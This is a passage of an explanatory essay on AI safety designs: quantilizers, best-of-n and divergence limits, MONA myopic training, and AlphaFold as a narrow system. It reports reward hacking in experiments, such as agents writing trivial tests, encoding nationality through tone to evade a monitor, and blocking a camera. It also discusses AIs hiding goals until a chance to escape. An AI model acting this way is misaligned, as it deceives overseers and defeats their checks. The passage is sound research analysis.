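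If hidden effects can be good without limit but bad only up to a point, Carey finds that either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee. If they can be good or bad without limit, only imitation guarantees anything. For example, half of the base's actions might have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out, so the base looks harmless, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half. Human actions may well have hidden effects like these if their long-run consequences are large and hard to foresee.

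Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, although the designers wanted it to travel. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human attempts. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks, but did much better than plain imitation only on the hopping robot with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, even in a pinball game where the theorem's assumption held. One possible reason is a shortage of examples. Carey had 3,835 human attempts for the robot but only 380 for pinball, so the top 1% of pinball attempts was only about four.

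### How much harm success can cost

Suppose that an action drawn from the base succeeds at a task with probability *p* and causes a catastrophe with probability *h*. If the score ranks successful actions above all others, a quantilizer succeeds with probability *p*/*q* as long as *q* is at least *p*. To succeed every time, it needs *q* = *p*, and its probability of catastrophe can then be as high as *h*/*p*.

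| Base succeeds | Base causes catastrophe | Upper bound on catastrophe at *q* = *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | No protection |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | No protection |

Lowering *q* raises the chance of success and the bound on catastrophe by the same factor. If the builders want success with probability at least *s* and will accept a catastrophe with probability at most *t*, the bound can guarantee both only if

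*p* / *h* ≥ *s* / *t*.

To guarantee a 90% chance of success with at most a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, a quantilizer needs a base distribution that succeeds at least 900 times as often as it causes catastrophe. Only some tasks meet this condition. Difficulty matters less than how often trusted people succeed at the task compared with how often they do terrible harm.

A catastrophe is not certain even when the bound gives no protection. At *q* = *p* the quantilizer picks at random from the base's successful actions, so its true risk is the share of those actions that are catastrophic. If hardly any way of making a particular vaccine is catastrophic, the quantilizer is safe even when success is very rare. A pivotal act, such as stopping every dangerous AI project in the world, is less promising. People almost never manage it, and a large share of the plans that would work might be violent.

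### Repeated choices

These bounds apply to a single choice. A quantilizer that makes *T* choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. At *q* = 0.1, that limit is ten billion after ten choices.

If each choice does its own separate harm, the total harm is at most 1/*q* times the base's. It can be much greater if the harm depends on a combination of choices. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base, while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs them as a program. No single trade matters, and *q* = 0.5 at most doubles the probability of each one. But over a million minutes the system could write the code of a dangerous AI, which coin tosses would practically never do.

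The builders can avoid this by having the system choose a whole plan at once, though it gains less. Suppose a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and its score is their sum. A base that picks evenly at random scores 1 on average. With *q* = 1/8, a quantilizer that picks each number separately averages 1.88 and can multiply harm by 64. If it picks the pair together, it averages 1.67 and can multiply harm by only 8.

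Choosing whole plans also requires a base that contains successful ones. If people complete each of ten steps with probability 0.1, they complete all ten once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer then needs a *q* of about one in ten billion to succeed reliably, and its bound is as weak as if it had chosen each step separately.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-*n* sampling. A language model writes *n* answers to a question, then a second network, the reward model, scores them and picks the best. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, report that developers use such methods widely in training the leading models.

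The system can return an answer only if that answer is among the *n* samples, which happens with probability at most *n* × *B*(*a*). Best-of-*n* therefore obeys the quantilizer's bound with *q* = 1/*n*. It is slightly less effective for the same bound, as expected from the optimality theorem. If the base succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 always succeeds, but 1,000 samples contain a success only 63% of the time. Taking 3,000 samples raises this to 95% but also triples the bound on harm.

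The same bound explains why too many samples can make answers worse. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the base. If we treat squared error as the harm, best-of-*n* can raise its average to at most *n* × ε², so the typical error in the chosen answer's score is at most √*n* × ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000.

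Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-*n* falls short of a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

*C*/*n* + √*n* × ε,

where *C* measures how rarely the base produces the good policy's answers. The first term shrinks with more samples, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows, because so is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the shortfall really does grow like √*n* × ε. They warn that developers may have no way of knowing how many samples are too many, especially for a particular question.

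Their alternative sets the strength of the limit separately from the amount of computing. It weights each sample in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, gives samples below the threshold zero weight, and picks one at random according to the weights. A quantilizer would give all samples above the threshold equal weight. Once the strength of the limit is fixed, extra samples cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. On school mathematics problems, best-of-*n* became more accurate and then less accurate as the number of samples grew, while the alternative kept its gains.

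Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are problems where the shortfall is at least a quarter of √*C* × ε. If the good policy consists of the base's own successful answers, *C* is 1/*p*, so the reward model has to be more accurate when the base succeeds less often. With ε = 0.01, the unavoidable shortfall can be 0.025 when the base succeeds once in 100 times and 0.25 when it succeeds once in 10,000.

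Three papers from 2026 extend these results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, reports that for a broad class of methods that select among samples, results inevitably improve and then decline. *Best-of-Tails* looks for a compromise between the optimism of best-of-*n* and the caution of methods like the one Huang and colleagues propose. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* considers a system that picks the best of the answers that pass a safety filter. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, and selection can favour them. If one accepted answer in 10,000 is unsafe, the best of 100 accepted answers could be unsafe up to 1% of the time.

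### Limits on average divergence

Most developers who keep a system close to a trusted one limit an average instead of capping every action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to score well with a reward model and penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For a new policy *P* and a base *B*, the divergence is

KL = Σ *P*(*a*) × log(*P*(*a*)/*B*(*a*)).

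A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6. But a policy that is allowed a divergence of log 100 can do things the quantilizer can't. Suppose it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to *x* and scales down everything else evenly. The divergence is then almost exactly

*x* × log(1,000,000 × *x*) + (1 − *x*) × log(1 − *x*),

which reaches log 100 when *x* is about 0.38. The quantilizer keeps the same event at or below one in 10,000. KL is more permissive because it counts only the logarithm of the increase, so making an event 380,000 times likelier costs little more than making it 38,000 times likelier would at the same final probability.

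The chi-squared divergence (χ²) falls between the two. It is the average of *P*(*a*)/*B*(*a*) under the new policy, minus 1, and it equals 99 for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The table shows how likely a rare event can become under each limit.

| Limit | One-in-a-million event | One-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times likelier | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| χ² of at most 99 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
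| KL of at most log 100 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Under the KL limit, making the event a thousand times rarer in the base hardly reduces the danger. A base that almost never does harm therefore gives much less protection than it would with a quantilizer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL limit can fail even when extremely tight. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the reward as the true value plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning enormous errors are not very rare.

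Suppose that a base policy gets a reward above *x* with probability 1/*x*², so its average reward is 2. A new policy that gets rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, instead of once in a million, raises the average to about 22, and its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.08. If it instead gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average is again about 22, but the divergence falls to 0.00015. If these huge rewards are errors, the new policy has a much higher average reward but is no more useful than the base policy.

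If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty can instead raise the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast for a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value returns to the base's average if the errors are heavy-tailed, but can grow without limit if they are sufficiently light-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, a very small *q* may therefore do no better on average than the base, even where it does no harm.

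Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on random text and on text from a chatbot, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward, but using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely with those models. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true value, and later sources of reward may have heavier tails.

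Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee based on χ². Let *r* be the correlation between the score and the true reward under the base. Let *S* be a new policy's gain in score and *G* its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. Their theorem is

*G* ≥ (*S* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*.

The theorem applies to a quantilizer, whose χ² is 1/*q* − 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and scores under the base follow a bell curve.

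| *q* | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | None |

The score keeps rising as *q* falls, but the guaranteed benefit is largest near *q* = 0.2 and disappears well before *q* = 0.01. Even with a score this good, the builders can be sure of a benefit only from mild optimisation. The true reward may rise at *q* = 0.01, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee it.

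Laidlaw and colleagues also compared penalties in several simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars were meant to reduce everyone's travel time but were scored on the average speed of traffic. Without a penalty, they learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty |
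|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Outside the chatbot task, this χ² penalty applies to the situations a policy gets into as well as the actions it takes. That matters in the insulin task, because doses only slightly below the trusted policy's can add up to dangerous glucose levels. In these tasks a limit made the system better than the trusted policy and far better than unlimited optimisation. But Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which builders often can't measure.

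### When the base distribution is itself a model

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a trustworthy person might do, so in practice the base would be a model trained to imitate people, and the harm bound would apply to what the model does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a serious weakness.

A careful imitator remains uncertain about how people will behave after an event with no precedent in its training data. They might go on behaving normally, or they might start doing whatever maximises a certain reward. The data cannot rule out the second hypothesis, so the imitator gives it some probability, and more if it is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this to get nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to an ideal imitator in KL divergence. More training data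 reduces the problem very slowly, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

A quantilizer's stricter cap doesn't solve the problem, because the imitator assigns the bad policy a fixed share of its probability. If that share is one in 1,000, the cap at *q* = 0.001 allows the system to choose the policy with certainty.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20, the agent used much of the budget early on to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then used little more of it. With a budget of 10, the agent shifted towards silence less completely. A budget of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that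 even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. Another language model rated the original model's teaching above the budget-10 agent's in 85% of comparisons.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the human that is still plausible. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action. A quantilizer that caps each action's probability at some multiple of the imitator's would then also keep it within that multiple of the person's. When the plausible models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help.

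Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, and that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance". They hope for a system that is "decently-superhuman" and avoids catastrophe. Such a system would be good enough for many tasks but might lose to rivals.

Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, is more doubtful in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He imagines asking a language model to write what a good and very capable person would do, then sampling many answers and keeping the best. A single sample is about as safe and capable as a person. With more samples, the system can find the work of a brilliant biologist on an exceptionally good day, but it may also find the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. He concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent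 that it becomes more powerful than its base.

Jermyn also thinks quantilizers need too much compute. Halving *q* doubles the number of samples but adds only one bit of selection, so a thousand samples give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. Developers might gain more by training a larger model. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected answers, so that developers wouldn't have to generate all the samples each time.

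The same commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than other kinds of AI system, not safer than the model it samples from. This seems right, and Jermyn's conclusion about risk is too general, because more selection increases the danger proportionally only if harmful answers rank as highly as good ones. But the commenter agreed that an unsafe base model is a problem, and thought it more important than the trade-off from selection.

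Another suggestion was to train a model repeatedly on its own outputs, so that its standard for good research gradually improves. Each round might stay close to the last, but the factors by which the rounds raise an answer's probability could multiply, as they do for repeated choices. If each round kept only the best tenth of the answers, six rounds could make an answer a million times more likely than in the original base distribution.

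### Choosing q

The builders also have to choose *q* without knowing where performance will collapse. *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* argues that there is no principled way to choose it, because a value that is safe in one possible world may be disastrous in another, and the builders may not know which world they are in. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

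The signallers example shows how this could happen. At *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer already sends the trains straight on almost every time. Lowering *q* to 0.0001 improves its score slightly but raises the chance of a crash to 1%, and at 0.000001 it always causes a crash. Builders who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

The builders could choose *q* from the harm bound if they knew how often the base causes a catastrophe, but that rate is hard to measure when no catastrophe has ever happened. From a million independent records without one, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about three in a million. At *q* = 0.001, the bound on the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is then about three in 1,000. To lower that bound to one in a million at the same *q*, they would need about three billion clean records, all from situations like the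 one the system will face.

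## Myopic agents trained on approval of each step

A myopic agent is trained on rewards over a limited time horizon, whereas a quantilizer is limited in how hard it searches. If the myopic agent were rewarded only for the immediate results of each step, it would have no reason to do groundwork, so its designers also train it on an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later.

Christiano described this kind of agent in 2014 and called it approval-directed. For each possible action, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give after thinking about the action for, say, a few hours, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike an ordinary chess program, which plays to win, an approval-directed one makes the moves its overseer thinks are good.

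Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains why training on approval of each step might prevent manipulation. An agent that wants a high rating at the end of a project could get it by deceiving or brainwashing the person who gives it. With an approval-directed agent, the overseer rates that plan before the agent carries it out, and so will rate it badly because they have not yet been brainwashed. Christiano also expected errors to be mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent works carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its owners and hide it.

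Christiano accepted that this limits the agent's ability, since it takes only actions that look good to both itself and the overseer. He hoped to make overseers more capable as the agents improved.

### What MONA rewards

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Let *r*₀ be the reward for the agent's present step and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on the rewards for later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

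*r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ,

usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. MONA trains it to maximise

*r*₀ + *A*,

where *A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a coding agent writes some tests, then writes a program and is rewarded for the share of tests the program passes. The overseer gives thorough tests 0.9, but the program passes only 70% of them, for a total reward of 1.6. The overseer gives trivial tests 0.8, and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.8. Ordinary training reinforces the higher total, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's score alone, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. This works as long as the overseer scores trivial tests slightly lower, even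 if it doesn't recognise them as a way to game the later reward.

If the overseer scored both kinds of test 0.9, MONA would not push the agent towards either, and the agent would probably keep whatever habit it already had. If the overseer preferred trivial tests, the agent would learn the trick under MONA. Filan (2025) pressed David Lindner, one of the method's developers, on this point in the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner replied that the early steps of such tricks usually look odd to people, so they should score lower than ordinary work.

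Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not any later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, for example by telling a user what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues think such single-step tricks are easier to catch, because the agent has fewer options and cannot first lead people into a situation they don't understand.

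### The experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the main comparisons on the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

The coding task was a real version of the example above. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that was already so good at these problems that the researchers told it to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it. Another copy of the model scored the agent's tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.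 Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents scored lower on their own tests, which determined the measured reward, but higher on hidden tests of whether the programs worked.

Lindner told Filan that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone, so the result may depend on the overseer rewarding thoroughness slightly without being told to, as a human reviewer probably would too.

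In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

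The ordinary agent scored nearly 1, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, making Welsh applicants sound promising and English ones doubtful. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change didn't affect its performance. It earned almost 0.6 less per decision than the ordinary agent, and that entire difference depended on information that the agents were not supposed to use. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. The penalty for mentioning nationality therefore doesn't explain the concealment, and the researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject.

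The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a grid of 16 squares. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. An agent trained to look one step ahead, with approval based on the intended behaviour, did the task properly. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon long enough for that and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that initially blocked the camera every time.

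In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent collusion.

The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the longer task was a toy problem. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, said in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about the work that the team had tried more realistic tasks but struggled to make even ordinary reinforcement learning work over many steps. The core team has since moved on to other projects.

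### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on what the agent's action causes. In a variation on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the agent's action. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the outcome.

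Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could have used |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | The agent can learn plans that the overseer can appreciate but could not carry out |
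| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | More plans qualify, but traders may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and sees the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
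| The agent finishes the task in the real world | MONA becomes ordinary training |

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to compare such choices by experiment. In the original team's released data, an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

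This is weak evidence that learned approval makes agents useless, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting only once. It is also weak evidence of safety because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The coding experiment is better evidence that an imperfect overseer can be good enough, since the agent improved even though a language model supplied the approval.

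### A sacrifice in chess

Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for a step's future benefits only through the overseer's estimate of them. It therefore won't learn a strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, even if the strategy would work well and the agent can see why.

Suppose a chess program can give up its queen and force checkmate nine moves later, or make a quiet move that leaves the game even. Only the final result earns a reward, so the overseer's estimate determines which move the program learns.

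| | Quiet move | Queen sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning with best play | 50% | 100% |
| Overseer's estimate | 50% | 5% |

With ordinary training, the program would try the sacrifice in some practice games, win and learn to repeat it. MONA would teach it the quiet move. Farquhar and colleagues give the real example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. The researchers think that move would have been difficult or impossible to produce with MONA.

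The program can still play better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an expert's true prospects from each position, assuming the expert plays on alone, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It may do better, because it compares every legal move while the expert may overlook some. But it misses the sacrifice if the expert would fail to find the mate, since the expert's true chance of winning after giving up the queen is only 5%. If the approval instead reflects the best possible play, MONA finds the best strategy. The agent is limited by how well the overseer judges where a step will lead, not by how well the overseer can play.

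Farquhar and colleagues think this loss is worth accepting for strongly superhuman systems. Move 37 was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward is imperfect, people may be unable to tell whether a plan that nobody understands is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

### Byrnes's objection

The loss might extend well beyond rare brilliant ideas. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, argues that the alignment tax could be "infinite", meaning that the AI couldn't do anything significant. He considers a version of the method he learned from Karnofsky, in which the AI thinks in a sealed environment for up to a set time and then proposes a step. People occasionally audit a proposal before anyone carries it out, and train the AI only on the thinking that led to it.

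Byrnes stresses how strange such an AI's motives would be. Even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss, but the AI would write each email as if the world were about to end and only the boss's verdict on that email mattered. So its auditor can't assume that it proposed a step because the step would help the project.

In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature its factory tempers the steel in its bolts. This may be an excellent question, but to train the AI to ask it, the auditor has to recognize that it, out of a thousand or a million similar questions, is the one that advances the design. Byrnes thinks this could require repeating much of the work that led the AI to the question.

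The AI would also be bad at finding things out. Suppose it says it is unsure about the legal limits on laser pulses and asks to buy a safety standard for $225. The auditor can't see whether it is really unsure. Training would favour requests that seem likely to resolve the AI's doubts, whether or not they do. In an example from Byrnes's 2026 post, an AI trying to invent nanotechnology might need to pursue ideas that its overseer doesn't understand well enough to rate.

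This is a claim of task insufficiency, much stronger than the chess example supports. It depends on the AI having no tendency of its own to advance the project. Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and says his conclusions may not apply to language models. A language model has learned from human writing how people carry out a project, so most of the steps it proposes may be sensible before anyone rates them. The auditor's job would then be easier than finding one useful question among a million. Byrnes thought that the tax might be zero or negative for the AI systems of the time.

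### Giving the overseer more foresight

Judging a step is often easier than finding it. An overseer who could never find a nine-move checkmate can follow it if the program writes out the moves, and can then raise their estimate for the sacrifice from 5% to 100%. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain each step before the overseer rates it. Shah also noted that the agents in the group's language-model experiments improved at the real task even where the overseer was no stronger than the agent, though feedback on the final decisions contributed to the improvement.

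Explanations work less well where nobody can check them move by move. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also give the agent more room to mislead the overseer within a single step. And the overseer has to rate the good step above every bad one that sounds equally convincing, which is harder than recognising a good step on its own.

Other AI systems can help the overseer judge steps. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post suggested having copies of the agent debate each step in front of a human judge. One copy might point out that an impressive step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. If people couldn't follow a correct leap, the judge would rate it below a series of smaller steps to the same conclusion. In the chess example, an overseer with an ordinary chess program would approve the sacrifice at once. But the overseer then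 has to trust the helper, which may have flaws of its own.

A third remedy gives the agent some foresight of its own. Instead of looking only at the present step, training can count the actual rewards for the next *M* steps and add the overseer's approval at the end:

*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ + *A*, with *m* = *M*.

If the overseer can see four moves after the sacrifice that the game is won, *M* = 4 is enough for the program to learn it. Let *u* be the number of steps before a useful plan starts to look good to the overseer, and let *h* be the number before a harmful trick pays off. A suitable horizon then exists only if

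*u* ≤ *M* < *h*

for some *M*. This is a sweet spot measured in steps. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, Farquhar and colleagues found that the harder the trick was, the further ahead the agent could safely look.

But builders seldom know *h*, so they would have to guess cautiously. The condition is also only a rule of thumb, because an agent may learn a longer trick if the first steps happen to earn reward within its horizon. Looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better path looks worse halfway along.

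Making evaluation easier and giving the overseer AI help both address task insufficiency, since they let the agent learn plans it would otherwise miss. They also cost money that a less careful rival can save, so they don't address competitive insufficiency. A longer horizon helps with both kinds of insufficiency, because the agent learns more from real results and needs less from the overseer, but it again allows any trick that the agent can complete within that horizon.

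### Competitiveness in training and in performance

MONA does differently on each of Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness. Its training can take a lot of compute. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post imagined an agent learning to use a computer through a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each, with models spending 10,000 tokens debating every action, or a thousand tokens of debate for each token of action. Shah replied that a weak agent wouldn't need a debate, and that one step could cover perhaps a hundred such actions. With the same amount of debate per step, the ratio would then fall to ten. But longer steps leave more room for single-step tricks. Auditing only a small fraction of steps, as in the version Byrnes describes, would also reduce the compute needed.

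Performance depends on how well people can measure success. In Go or chess, where the measure is exact, an agent trained on results should win. In the coding task, where the agent could manipulate the measure, MONA produced the better programmer. Other fields may have no results to train on. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post from the research organisation Ought, gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples, and argues that people can still apply AI to them by supervising its reasoning.

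Feedback on each step can also be better than feedback on results where both are available. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that rewarding each correct step of a solution improved performance more than rewarding only the final answer. This shows that judgements of single steps can be very informative, but not that myopia has no drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues' ordinary agents also received a reward for each step, and learned to cheat because training credited earlier steps with later rewards.

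The commenter who imagined the computer-using agent also asked, in January 2025, why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked. Shah answered that it often lowers the measured reward, and that serious reward hacking was still rare. The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. Later evidence that deployed models seek reward makes the rarity of serious reward hacking a weaker reason to wait. A commercial obstacle remains, because a company that compared the two coding agents by the tests they wrote for themselves would choose the one that cheated. The company would see MONA's advantage only with a better measure that it didn't use in training.

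### Whether the agent cares only about its present step

MONA determines what training rewards, but the finished agent may have different goals. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, so training on short steps can produce behaviour that extends over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues say their method offers no guarantee. An agent might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its future self to pursuing them, even though training never rewarded this.

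Byrnes explains how such goals might arise. To predict an audit, the AI needs to predict what the auditor expects to happen later, so it will form expectations about the future. Outcomes it expects to be good will tend to go with good ratings, and it may come to want those outcomes for their own sake. Training would correct the AI if it gave up approval now for a later goal. But as long as the goal and the approval recommend the same steps, training strengthens both. They may not recommend different steps until the AI meets a new situation, such as a chance to escape, and by then a correction may come too late. The Camera Dropbox agent unlearned its trick because it performed the trick during training and missed out on reward, but an AI that waits for its chance would not act on its goal during training, so training would not correct it.

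Karnofsky is more hopeful. According to Byrnes, he accepts that an AI trained on approval of each step could still acquire unintended goals, but thinks this is noticeably less likely than problems from ordinary training that rewards unintended outcomes.

Approval can also reward a long-term plan directly. Filan retells an example from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in which an AI writes a book and an overseer rates it paragraph by paragraph. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished book. If they imagine a bestseller and don't notice that it will be propaganda for AI, the rating rewards the first step of a plan to write propaganda. The AI then learns to plan for the end of the book, even though its reward for each paragraph is only that paragraph's rating.

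The myopic agent therefore does not meet the definition of a bounded design. MONA limits only the training, whereas a quantilizer's limit applies to the finished system's choices. If the agent has long-term goals after training, nothing in the method stops it from acting on them.

Shorter steps might make such goals less dangerous. Byrnes worries most about an AI that thinks for hours before each proposal, because it would practice planning, inventing strategies and predicting its auditors. It could then use those skills to make its next proposal the start of an escape. If it could do only a little hidden thinking per step, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal, but he would also doubt that it could do much useful work.

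## AlphaFold and other narrow systems as counterexamples

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the obvious counterexample to the safety-capability dilemma. It does an important scientific job far better than people can, and it couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. The five designs all try to restrain a system that has broad abilities or might acquire them, whereas AlphaFold has none.

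### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. But finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, as Hill and Stein (2026) explain in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*.

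*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version of the program, which made the breakthrough. AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. One part of a neural network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and keeps the entries consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A second part starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and turns each one into place. The program repeats the process several times, using each result as a new input. It outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

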